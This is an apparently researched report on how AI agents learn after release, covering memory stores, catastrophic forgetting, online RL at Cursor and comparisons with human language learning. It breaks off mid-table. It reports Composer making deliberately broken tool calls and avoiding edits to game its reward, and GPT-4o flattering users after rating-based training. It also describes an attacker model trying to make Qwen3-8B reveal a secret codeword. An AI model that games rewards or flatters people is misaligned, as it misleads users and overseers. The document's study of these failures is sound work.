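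Most of the real advantage came from reaching a first working solution sooner. With experience, Kimi K3 got there 9.2 minutes sooner and Sonnet 4.6 got there 8.6 minutes sooner. When Qin and colleagues started the clock at each agent's first working solution and subtracted that solution's score, the advantage disappeared for all five agents, so experience hadn't made them better at improving a solution once they had one.

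The agents do carry something over from earlier tasks. Reusing a forecasting program or remembering how to set up an experiment saves time, which could matter a lot in a job with many short tasks. This advantage fades once a fresh agent has had time to work out the same things. In one series, Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per problem, and the benefit of experience to the final solution shrank as the time increased.

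A different explanation is that some problems left little room for improvement. If a fresh agent can get close to the best achievable score in 30 minutes, lessons from earlier work can't raise the final result much. Experience didn't improve the final results of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two agents that did best from a fresh start, while Sonnet 4.6, which did worst, improved by 7.6 points. The experiment can't fully separate this ceiling from a failure to carry lessons over. Most comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs. When the team repeated the experiment three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, the speed advantage varied by up to 7 points, so the smaller speed gains in the table are uncertain.

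Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. Agents worked through a series of energy-forecasting problems, starting each one afresh but with cards they had written about findings from earlier experiments. The cards included the evidence for each finding and the conditions under which it should hold. Other runs used cards from an unrelated series, or none. Compared with irrelevant cards, relevant ones gave three of the four agents better first solutions but slowed their search. The fourth, Sonnet 4.6, produced worse first solutions but searched faster. Relevant cards did not consistently improve the final results, and in one case very specific advice kept Sonnet 4.6 working with a weaker type of forecasting model.

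## Learning from use after release

Qin and colleagues set up their agents to keep something from each problem. By default, a released model keeps nothing, because its parameters stay fixed and its context is lost after each session. An agent that takes an hour to work out a firm's refund rules on Monday has to work them out again on Tuesday. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its parameters either. If the chatbot seems to remember a user, its harness has saved text from earlier conversations.

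Companies have practical reasons not to keep training a model after release. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, mention the cost of training equipment and the need to repeat safety tests after every update. Transformer adds that malicious users could easily teach the model to be racist if users' comments changed it directly. The main technical reason is catastrophic forgetting.

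### How new training overwrites old abilities

Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the current examples. If all of those examples are new, that error does not measure the damage to older abilities that depend on the same parameters.

A network with only two parameters, w₁ and w₂, can show the effect. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the network has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and its two parameters, w₁ and w₂, both equal 1. Training then teaches it that (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second number is 0, w₂ has no effect on the error, so training changes only w₁, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

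With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, the network would get both examples right, so it had the capacity for both. Training on the two together would have found those values. It forgot the first because it was trained on them one after the other. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in 1989, and much larger networks also have it. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Luo and colleagues, which found that forgetting in language models got worse as the models got larger.

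One remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, which mixes old examples with the new ones. It requires the old examples, although Huang and colleagues (2024) had a model generate substitutes. Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. Biderman and colleagues summed up the trade-off in the title of their 2024 paper, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less".

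### Lessons stored outside the model

Storing lessons as text avoids the problem, because the parameters don't change. Tablan and colleagues tested this with Spark, a shared memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company, on 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In each task, the agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and updates the bank's database. It succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. The bank's rules are spread over about 700 documents, which the agent can search. Leading models had succeeded on only about 25% of attempts.

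Each agent went through all 97 tasks four times. One version could search the documents but kept nothing between attempts. Another was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. At the end of a conversation, the second and third versions wrote a rule about what to do or avoid in that kind of situation. Spark stored the rule, and the agent could search for it in later conversations.

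Tablan and colleagues also tested whether one model could use another's rules. They froze the rules that Mistral Large, an open model, and Claude Sonnet 5 had written, then gave each model the other's rules.

| Model and what it could use | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, documents only | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, rules from success or failure | 10.3% | 16 |
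| Mistral Large, rules from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large, Sonnet's rules | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, documents only | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, rules from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral's rules | 31.4% | 46 |

In the first round, the three versions of Mistral Large solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks, a difference that chance could explain. By the fourth round, the version that received only success-or-failure feedback solved 14, and the version that received corrections solved 23. The version without memory solved about as many as in the first round. Sonnet 5 with corrections improved from 26 tasks to 48.

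With Sonnet's rules, Mistral did slightly better than Sonnet did without any. It also did better than it had with its own rules, but the table exaggerates this difference because Sonnet's rules were complete from the start, whereas Mistral's own store began empty. In its last round with its own rules, Mistral succeeded on 23.7% of tasks, much closer to the 28.9% it achieved with Sonnet's.

The agents met each task four times, so the store might have held the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, so the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. They also argue that rules which help a different model must contain real knowledge of the task. Helping a different model does rule out notes that only their writer could use, but stored answers would help a different model too. The rules could have contained answers, because after a failure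 the writer could see the correct actions, and the harness checked that the rule reproduced the important values exactly.

Their data contain a better test. By the time an agent reached the last tasks in the first round, its store already held rules from most of the others. If the agent had learned from those rules how to handle banking problems in general, it should have done better in that round than the agent without memory, but it did not do measurably better with either model. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule, and they say that the study does not measure generalisation to new types of task. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn to handle recurring cases, which are common in customer service, but this is a much narrower kind of learning than getting better at a job.

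The feedback was also perfect, whereas a real company's feedback may be late, missing or wrong. Each condition ran only once, so the margins of error leave out variation between runs.

A stored lesson can also do harm when an agent applies it to the wrong task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair programs with several families of errors, such as errors in ordering or at the boundaries of a list, and write short instructions for itself as it worked. The agent's average score was 0.775 when it never updated its instructions, 0.713 when it applied a rule learned from boundary errors to every family, and 0.816 when it used that rule only for boundary errors.

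The agent's parameters were fixed, so nothing had overwritten its old abilities. It got worse at some tasks because its context contained the wrong text, and removing that text would restore its performance. But Cheng and colleagues labelled each task with its family, whereas an agent in real use would have to work out for itself which lessons apply.

### Lessons trained into the parameters

Fallah and colleagues built CLaaS (short for "continual learning as a service"), a system that records an agent's attempts as it works, trains a LoRA adapter on them in the background, and loads the updated version without interrupting the work. Each situation occurs only once, so the system can't compare a group of attempts at the same situation, as is common in reinforcement learning. It partly makes up for this through replay, keeping each attempt in a buffer and using it in many updates.

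Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to obey several rules in its instructions, such as keeping a codeword secret, while another model tried to trick it into breaking one. The attacker had up to three tries at each scenario and learned from its failures. There were 100 scenarios, in five batches of 20. After each batch, the researchers saved a copy of the model so that they could test it on all five batches.

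For comparison, an in-context version kept its original parameters and put records of past attacks and feedback into its instructions. The table also includes two training methods that learn from the score alone, PPO and REINFORCE++, and a form of self-distillation, SDPO, that also uses written feedback. SDPO gives the feedback to a slowly changing copy of the model and trains the main model towards that copy's new predictions of what to say.

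| Method | Success on later batches | Forgetting | Final success on all batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| In-context records | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The in-context records did not help, while SDPO nearly tripled the original model's success rate. Replay contributed a great deal to SDPO's result, as its final success rate was only 45.3% when it discarded attempts after a single update. REINFORCE++ also improved with replay up to a point, but it collapsed when training kept using attempts that were 50 updates old, because the model had changed too much since producing them.

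The improvement on later batches is better evidence of general learning than the banking study provides, since the model had not seen those scenarios. But the improvement may still be largely elicitation. The original model already had much of the ability, since it resisted 54.3% of attacks when the attacker had only one try. The written feedback after every failure also contained the same rule, that the system's instructions take priority over the user's, and a model could improve a lot by learning to apply it consistently.

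The forgetting scores need some care too. Fallah and colleagues calculate

forgetting = average over earlier batches of (best score − final score)

The best score can never be lower than the final one, so random variation alone produces some apparent forgetting. This partly explains how the in-context version could "forget" when its parameters hadn't changed. Its context had also changed, because it dropped the oldest records once its instructions passed 20,000 tokens. More importantly, all five batches tested the same skill. The study doesn't report whether training damaged the model's mathematics or translation, the kind of loss that makes companies wary of updating a model.

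### Why the two trials favour different routes

The rules written from corrections raised Mistral Large's success rate to 2.6 times the baseline without changing its parameters. In CLaaS, records in the context gave slightly worse results than no records, and only changing the parameters helped. The studies differ in so many ways that both results could easily be right.

Part of the difference is the quality of the stored text. Spark kept one short rule from each conversation and returned it when the agent searched for something similar. The in-context version in CLaaS read up to 20,000 tokens of raw records each time, most of them about other scenarios. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that such records could distract a model, particularly a small one. Fallah and colleagues didn't test CLaaS against selected, rewritten notes, so they have shown only that training beats a weak form of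 memory.

The tasks also require different kinds of knowledge. A banking agent often fails because it lacks a particular fact, which a note can supply. Resisting manipulation is more like a habit, which the model needs in every reply, whatever form the attack takes. Habits are plausibly easier to train into a model than to write down in a note.

Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Georgia Tech invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, and trained models on generated articles and questions about them. Their method, Synapse, did especially well on questions that required linking several events, but searching a database worked better for exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane. Active Reading had a similar limit with questions about financial filings.

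### Training on what users accept

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained models on feedback from real users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company turned these choices into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

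0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. At the time, Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated version and collect the data for the next update. Each version's parameters stayed fixed while people used it, so the model learned between versions.

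Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. The new one would make 79, and users would accept about 38% of them, which is again 30. If the two figures cover comparable use, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and were interrupted by fewer bad ones. That is an improvement, and it was one of Cursor's aims, but these figures are not evidence that the model became better at writing code.

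Rewarding acceptance can also encourage the wrong suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began to count how much of the accepted text stayed in the program. Cursor's full reward also takes a suggestion's size into account.

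By March 2026, Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model's parameters and checks the result on its own benchmarks. A full cycle takes about five hours. In a test that gave different users different versions, edits by the updated Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The updated version also responded 10.3% faster, and the speed alone might have pleased users.

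Such a test has a control group, which many company reports lack. It can show that one version did better than another with real users, but it can't show that experience with users caused the difference. To show that, Cursor would also need to test a model that had received the same amount of extra training on simulated tasks. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these small changes, and companies choose which measures to publish.

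Cursor reports two ways in which Composer's training went wrong. Composer uses tools, for instance to read files, and training originally discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by penalising broken calls. Later, the model learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the model making fewer edits and changed the reward.

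In both cases, the model learned from experience to earn more reward, but in ways that made it less useful. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice when a model isn't helping. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. But a reward can fail to capture what users want even when they say they are happy.

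### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI thought that several changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used stored memories and more recent data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it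 had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

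The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training. If a model learns to win approval, its approval ratings will rise whether or not its answers improve. Detecting the difference requires a separate measure, such as whether the advice was correct or whether the person was still glad of it a month later.

Feedback trains a model to do what the feedback rewards. In banking, the reward depended on the database being correct, so a higher score meant more completed tasks. An accepted suggestion or a thumbs-up is only indirect evidence that the model helped, and a model can learn to get either one without helping.

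### Abilities that people have not put to use

A model's use can also grow or shrink without any change in the model. In March 2026, Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with the tasks for which people used Claude at work. It took the theoretical ratings from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who scored each task in a large US database of occupations. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

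For computer and mathematical jobs, the theoretical figure was 94%, while Anthropic's measure of actual use was 33%. The difference doesn't measure hidden ability, because Anthropic gives full weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely but only half weight to tasks that they do together with it. A profession that used Claude as an assistant for every task would score only about 50%. The measure also leaves out rare uses and covers only Claude.

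The theoretical scores are judgements about what models could do, based on the technology of early 2023. Newer models can do much more, so the scores may be too low. They may also be too high for some tasks, which can be harder in a real office than they seem in theory. Still, 97% of the use that Anthropic observed was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as possible.

One task with a score of 1 is authorising a drug refill and sending the prescription to a pharmacy. Anthropic had not seen Claude do this, but thought the rating was probably right. The law might prevent a clinic from using Claude for refills, or the clinic's records system might not be connected to it. Claude would then have an ability it had no opportunity to use. If the law changed the next day, clinics would use Claude more even though it had learned nothing. If Claude instead tried and failed because its instructions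 were poor, better instructions would bring out the unused ability, as in the elicitation experiments.

Anthropic lists the limitations of models as another possible reason for the gap. Patel puts much more weight on this. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he dismisses slow adoption by firms as an excuse for missing capabilities. He argues that most jobs require judgement and knowledge that people pick up at work, and that these vary from person to person and day to day. Usage data can't show which explanation is right, because a task that nobody gives to Claude may be one it can't do or one it hasn't had the opportunity to do. To find out, researchers would have to test Claude on those tasks under realistic conditions, with the legal and technical obstacles removed.

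### Whether the parameters must change

If Patel is right that jobs depend on this kind of learning, AI systems will need some way to do it. People disagree about whether that requires changing their parameters.

Patel sets out the case against his own view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Training is very inefficient, but a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The important measure is how quickly the finished model learns within a session, and this has been improving. People often say a new employee takes six months to become productive. A model that could keep that much work in its context could learn a job without changing its parameters.

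Several researchers expect something like this to be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks that continuing to scale up present systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might turn out to be easier than it seems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that language models would transform the world even without continual learning. His claim is compatible with Patel's view of what whole jobs require.

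Storing experience as text also lets a company read, correct or delete individual notes, and the banking study showed that a different model can use them. Training leaves no readable record, and a LoRA addition works only with the model it was trained with.

Keeping everything in the context is difficult because there is so much of it. Transformer reports that several companies offered contexts of one to two million tokens. Spread over six months, or about 125 working days, two million tokens comes to 16,000 a day. A model can write more than 6,000 tokens on one competition problem, so 16,000 would cover fewer than three such problems. Contexts may become much larger, but a model doesn't necessarily make good use of a longer one. Patel cites a remark by Amodei that performance may degrade when a model works with longer contexts than it was trained on.

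Most systems therefore summarise, and Patel doubts that summaries can convey every kind of skill. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagines teaching the saxophone by having one beginner try to play, fail, and write notes for the next. However good the notes become, each student is still playing for the first time. Epoch AI's card-game agents partly illustrate this in language models, since they remained far behind an expert even with a detailed strategy guide.

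The comparison may be unfair to language models. A beginner lacks the finger movements that the notes describe, whereas a model has usually practised something close to the task in training. If it already has the component skills, a note may be all it needs to combine them. The saxophone argument is strongest for skills that a model lacks and nobody can put into words. It is unclear how many jobs depend on such skills, and the improvement of newer models on the same card game suggests that the answer changes as models get better.

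Patel's other main argument is about compression. When people learn, they extract what matters instead of adding to an ever-longer record, and he thinks this is part of what allows them to generalise. The results from Morris and colleagues suggest that a network does something similar when it has too many passages to memorise. Written rules also compress experience, but a rule that an agent extracts from one conversation can't capture a pattern that only appears across thousands. A memory system could look for such patterns by periodically rewriting its notes. Spark derives new rules from groups of related ones, but Tablan and colleagues did not measure the effect of this process separately.

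He also thinks it is wasteful that companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models for users without improving the models in the process. This is a good argument for training on records of use, but that doesn't require a model that learns as it works. Cursor already trains a new version on such records every few hours and gives it to everyone. It is harder to learn things that apply only to one firm or user. Cursor has said that it is exploring versions for particular organisations, and the start-up Engram wants to train each customer's context into the model's parameters. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of Engram says that the usefulness of models is now limited more by their understanding of new situations than by their raw intelligence.

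Richard Sutton objects to having a separate training phase. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that the phrase "continual learning" should be unnecessary, because all learning is continual. He bases this on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world is therefore always an approximation, and the agent has to keep correcting it as its circumstances change. He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way, so they have a commercial interest in this approach.

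The hypothesis is a strong argument against a system that never learns after release, but a weaker one against fixed parameters, because an agent can also correct its picture of the world by revising its notes. To show that the parameters must change, Sutton would also need to argue that some corrections can't be made in text, as Patel does with his saxophone example.

Some designs fall between the two positions. Google's Titans, as Transformer describes it, attaches a small memory network to a large model. The small network updates its parameters whenever something surprising happens, while the large model stays fixed. The brain seems to divide learning in a similar way. In Transformer's account, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. People would then have a fast store and a slow one, although Patel says they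 have no division between parameters and temporary activity. An AI system could likewise keep recent facts in notes and gradually train lasting skills into its parameters.

Researchers could test this dispute directly by giving two copies of the same model the same months of work and feedback. One copy would keep well-organised notes, and the other would train on its experience. Researchers would then compare them on new assignments in the same job and on unrelated tasks. If Patel is right, the trained copy should do better on the new assignments. If training has caused catastrophic forgetting, it should show up on the unrelated tasks.

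## Comparisons with human learners

Patel's argument for learning on the job depends on a comparison with people, who seem to need far less experience than models do. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he describes models as a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training. He doesn't show how he got this figure, but comparing how much language people and models receive provides a rough check.

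### How much language each learner gets

Children encounter between 10 million and 100 million words by adolescence, according to *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026). *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) puts the total for a typical English-speaking child at no more than 100 million by age 12. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, since an English token averages about three-quarters of a word.

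| Model and training text | Compared with 100 million words | Compared with 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 1.4 trillion tokens | 10,500 times as much | 105,000 times |
| Llama 3, 15 trillion tokens | 110,000 times | 1.1 million times |

Patel's figure holds only when the model trained on the most text is compared with the child who hears the fewest words. Saldaña Ulloa warns that such comparisons are accurate only to an order of magnitude, partly because web text differs so much from the speech children hear.

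A ratio of amounts is also not a ratio of sample efficiency. Llama 3 had about ten times as much text as Chinchilla because Meta chose to keep training, not because Llama 3 learns ten times more slowly. To compare efficiency, one would have to give both learners the same test and find out how much each needed to pass it:

relative sample efficiency = words the person needs / words the model needs

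Llama 3 was trained on text about law, chemistry and programming, in several languages, so it would pass very different tests from a twelve-year-old. Suppose, for illustration, that this text covered what a thousand people with different jobs and backgrounds know, with little overlap. Dividing by a thousand to get one person's share would reduce the ratio from 110,000 to 110. Nobody knows the right number to divide by, but the breadth of the model's knowledge could plausibly explain a large part of the gap.

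Efficiency also depends on what the learner already knows. *ConlangBench* (2026) reports how well a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters translated into invented languages after training on about a million tokens of paired sentences. Its score out of 100 rose from 7.9 to 56.5 for Klingon and from 9.0 to 43.5 for Lojban, whose design differs fundamentally from that of natural languages. A million tokens is about 1% of the larger estimate for a child. But the model had already been trained on a vast amount of text in other languages, so it is closer to an adult learning a second language than to a baby.

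### Training on a child's budget of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, removes the difference in the amount of training data. Entrants in its Strict-Small track train a model on at most 10 million words, and those in its Strict track on at most 100 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes the challenge's aims as encouraging training methods that need less data and making models more like human learners so that experiments on them are more likely to apply to people.

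*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that entrants may go through the text in their word budget ten times, with no limit on computation. A model in the Strict track can therefore see a billion words in total, ten times as many as a child hears.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, by Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, describes the competition's aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between human and machine learners. In the 2025 round, the winner on language tasks in the Strict-Small track was a model trained to fill in hidden words, and the choice of hidden words changed during training. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with next-word prediction.

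Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, reported the highest score on the public Strict-Small leaderboard as of 8 September 2026, for a model developed by their own AI research system. The leaderboard is separate from the competition's awards. Its overall score combines seven language tests with two measures of similarity to people:

overall = (7 × language average + 2 × human-likeness average) / 9

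The leading model averaged 53.15 on the language tests and 4.10 on the human-likeness tests, for an overall score of 42.25. The best entry from another team scored 41.80. The human-likeness tests measure how well a model's predictions account for human reading times, and whether it learns words in the same order as children. Human-likeness scores are low because the reading test measures only how much a model's predictions explain beyond word length, word frequency and similar factors.

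The individual tests are more informative than the total. The leading model, an earlier version of it and the eight best entries from other teams scored between 67% and 73% at choosing the more grammatical of two sentences, where guessing would give 50%. They scored between 17% and 29% at keeping track of objects after someone has moved them, and between 36% and 41% on everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would give 37.5%.

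Oh and Linzen conclude that BabyLM models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text. For basic grammar, the gap in data therefore looks much closer to a factor of ten than to a million, if one accepts a learner that still makes many mistakes. The small models show almost no physical knowledge on these tests.

A few entries also have help that a child lacks. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for entries, allows a second model to write training text or give feedback. Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained their model partly on condensed rewrites of the original text, so it had a child's quantity of words but in a form prepared for efficient learning.

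### Senses, conversation and evolution

Word counts leave out what a child sees and touches. A child learns that cups fall and sponges squash by handling them. This experience could explain nearly all of the gap in physical knowledge, but it would explain much less of the gap in grammar, since models can learn a good deal of grammar from text alone. BabyLM used to have a track for training on pictures as well as text, but none of its entries in the 2025 round outperformed the organisers' baselines. Pictures are a poor substitute for moving around in the world, so this result is better evidence about current training methods than about the value of senses to a child.

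Children also take part in conversations, where they can ask what a word means and adults often adjust their speech to what the child can follow. BabyLM included a track meant to reproduce some of this, in which a small model learned by interacting with a larger one. No entry in that track outperformed the best models trained on plain text. Conversation could still account for some of the human advantage, particularly in learning what words refer to, but these experiments don't measure how much.

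Evolution gives children a starting point that a randomly initialised network lacks, and Chollet would count it among their priors. The right starting point can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Recurrent networks, for example, learn parity easily, while transformers rarely learn it at all. Inherited biases could therefore explain almost any share of the gap in spoken language, and there is no obvious way to measure how much they explain.

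Their contribution to reading must be less direct. As Saldaña Ulloa points out, writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a brain area for it. Children learn to read by being taught, and they use brain areas that evolved for other purposes.

### Learning a language from one book

A fairer comparison gives a person and a model the same material to study. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues did this with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no presence online. The person knew no Kalamang beforehand. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* provides a long grammar written by a linguist, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 pairs of translated sentences.

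Tanzer and colleagues scored translations with chrF, which compares short runs of characters in a translation with those in a reference translation:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of the translation's runs of characters that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the translation. If P is 50% and R is 60%, the score is about 58. A wrong sentence can share many runs with the correct one, so a score of 58 does not mean that 58% of the sentences are right.

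*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the main results for translating from English into Kalamang. The person scored 57.0 and the best model 45.8. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could hold the whole book in its context, scored 59.1. Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored between 56.6 and 58.2.

Whether Gemini had overtaken the human learner is less certain. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, say that models fell short of the human baseline in both the original study and Google's. Their account and Google's may rely on different measures, since Google's team also used human ratings. The rater had also produced the human translations and was not fluent in Kalamang.

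*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) lists other weaknesses in the comparison. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy, and the person could learn from them during the test. The book also describes Kalamang for linguists rather than teaching people to speak it. There was only one human learner, so the result can't show how well people in general would do.

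### Examples or explanations

To find out which parts of the book helped, Aycock and colleagues separated its translated examples from its explanations and gave them to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in different combinations. They scored the results with chrF++, which also accounts for word order.

| Text in the prompt | Approximate length, in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
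| None of the book | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples, tidied up, with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few examples chosen for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

For translation into Kalamang, the examples alone provided most of the benefit of the whole book:

(30.8 − 11.0) / (34.4 − 11.0) = 85%

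With the tidied examples, the share was 97%. The model did better with a few hundred words of well-chosen examples than with the entire book, perhaps because the relevant information was easier to find.

The explanations alone still provided half of the benefit. Aycock and colleagues attribute this mainly to the Kalamang words in the explanations, because scores closely followed how much of the test's vocabulary appeared in the prompt. A plain word list scored 29.1 into Kalamang, well above the explanations. They also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's examples for about an hour, and it scored 34.2, nearly the same as Gemini with the whole book.

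Aycock and colleagues tentatively suggest that people and models differ in how they learn from explanations. Research on education has found that people solve problems better after studying worked examples with explanations than after trying to discover the rules for themselves. But Aycock and colleagues did not give anyone the examples alone, so their own experiment doesn't show that a person would have done worse without the explanations.

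### Later tests of learning from explanations

A model could fail to benefit from Kalamang's grammar because it can't use explanations at all, or because there are too many of them. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, tested this with short grammar extracts for languages that no model could have seen, made by encrypting French and Latin with a new key for each of 1,400 test items. Some test words followed a rule that the grammar stated but never illustrated. They found that a model could learn from the explanations, though less well as the grammar became more complex. Fine-tuning on examples of step-by-step reasoning about the French-based languages improved this ability, but the improvement did not carry over well to the Latin-based ones.

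Petty and colleagues removed the examples altogether. They wrote artificial grammars that each defined two languages. A rule might put the verb before its object in one language and after it in the other. The prompt contained the full set of rules and a sentence to translate, and the model got credit only for an exact translation.

GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, about the size needed to describe a human language. It had little trouble changing word order but did worse when verbs needed endings that the original language lacked. It often chose the wrong word, invented one or left one untranslated. The model could evidently follow a rule it was given, so much of the difficulty may have been finding the right rules and words among thousands.

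Training can improve a model's use of such material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to translate several little-documented languages. Each prompt included dictionary entries, translated sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar. They trained one version to imitate correct translations and another with reinforcement learning that used the chrF score as the reward.

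| Model, with reference material in the prompt | Four languages it trained on | Five unrelated languages it did not |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34 | 18 |
| Imitation | 60 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 27 |

Imitation taught the model more about the training languages but made it worse at using a dictionary for a new language. Reinforcement learning made it better at learning from reference material, and the improvement carried over to languages from other families. Similarly, in the synthetic-biography experiments, practice on some people's biographies made a network better at learning about other people.

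Even after this training, grammar explanations helped least. The model scored 34.6 when translating into Kalamang, which was not one of its training languages. Removing the grammar passages from both training and testing lowered the score by 1.5 points, compared with 7.3 for the translated sentences and 8.4 for the dictionary. However, Šnajdr and colleagues gave the model only two grammar passages per sentence, chosen by overlap in wording, so the relevant rule may often have been missing.

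Shaw and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether people benefit more from explanations than models do. They had a linguist who knew no Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, translate 102 sentences into it using a dictionary and a 373-page grammar. GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences with the same material, and again with only the dictionary and the grammar's example sentences. To assess fluency, native speakers compared each translation with one by a native speaker. To assess accuracy, native speakers translated both back into English, and an English speaker judged which was closer to the original. On both scales, 100 means that the judges chose the translation as often as the native speaker's.

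| Translator and material | chrF | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dictionary and full grammar | 17.7 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
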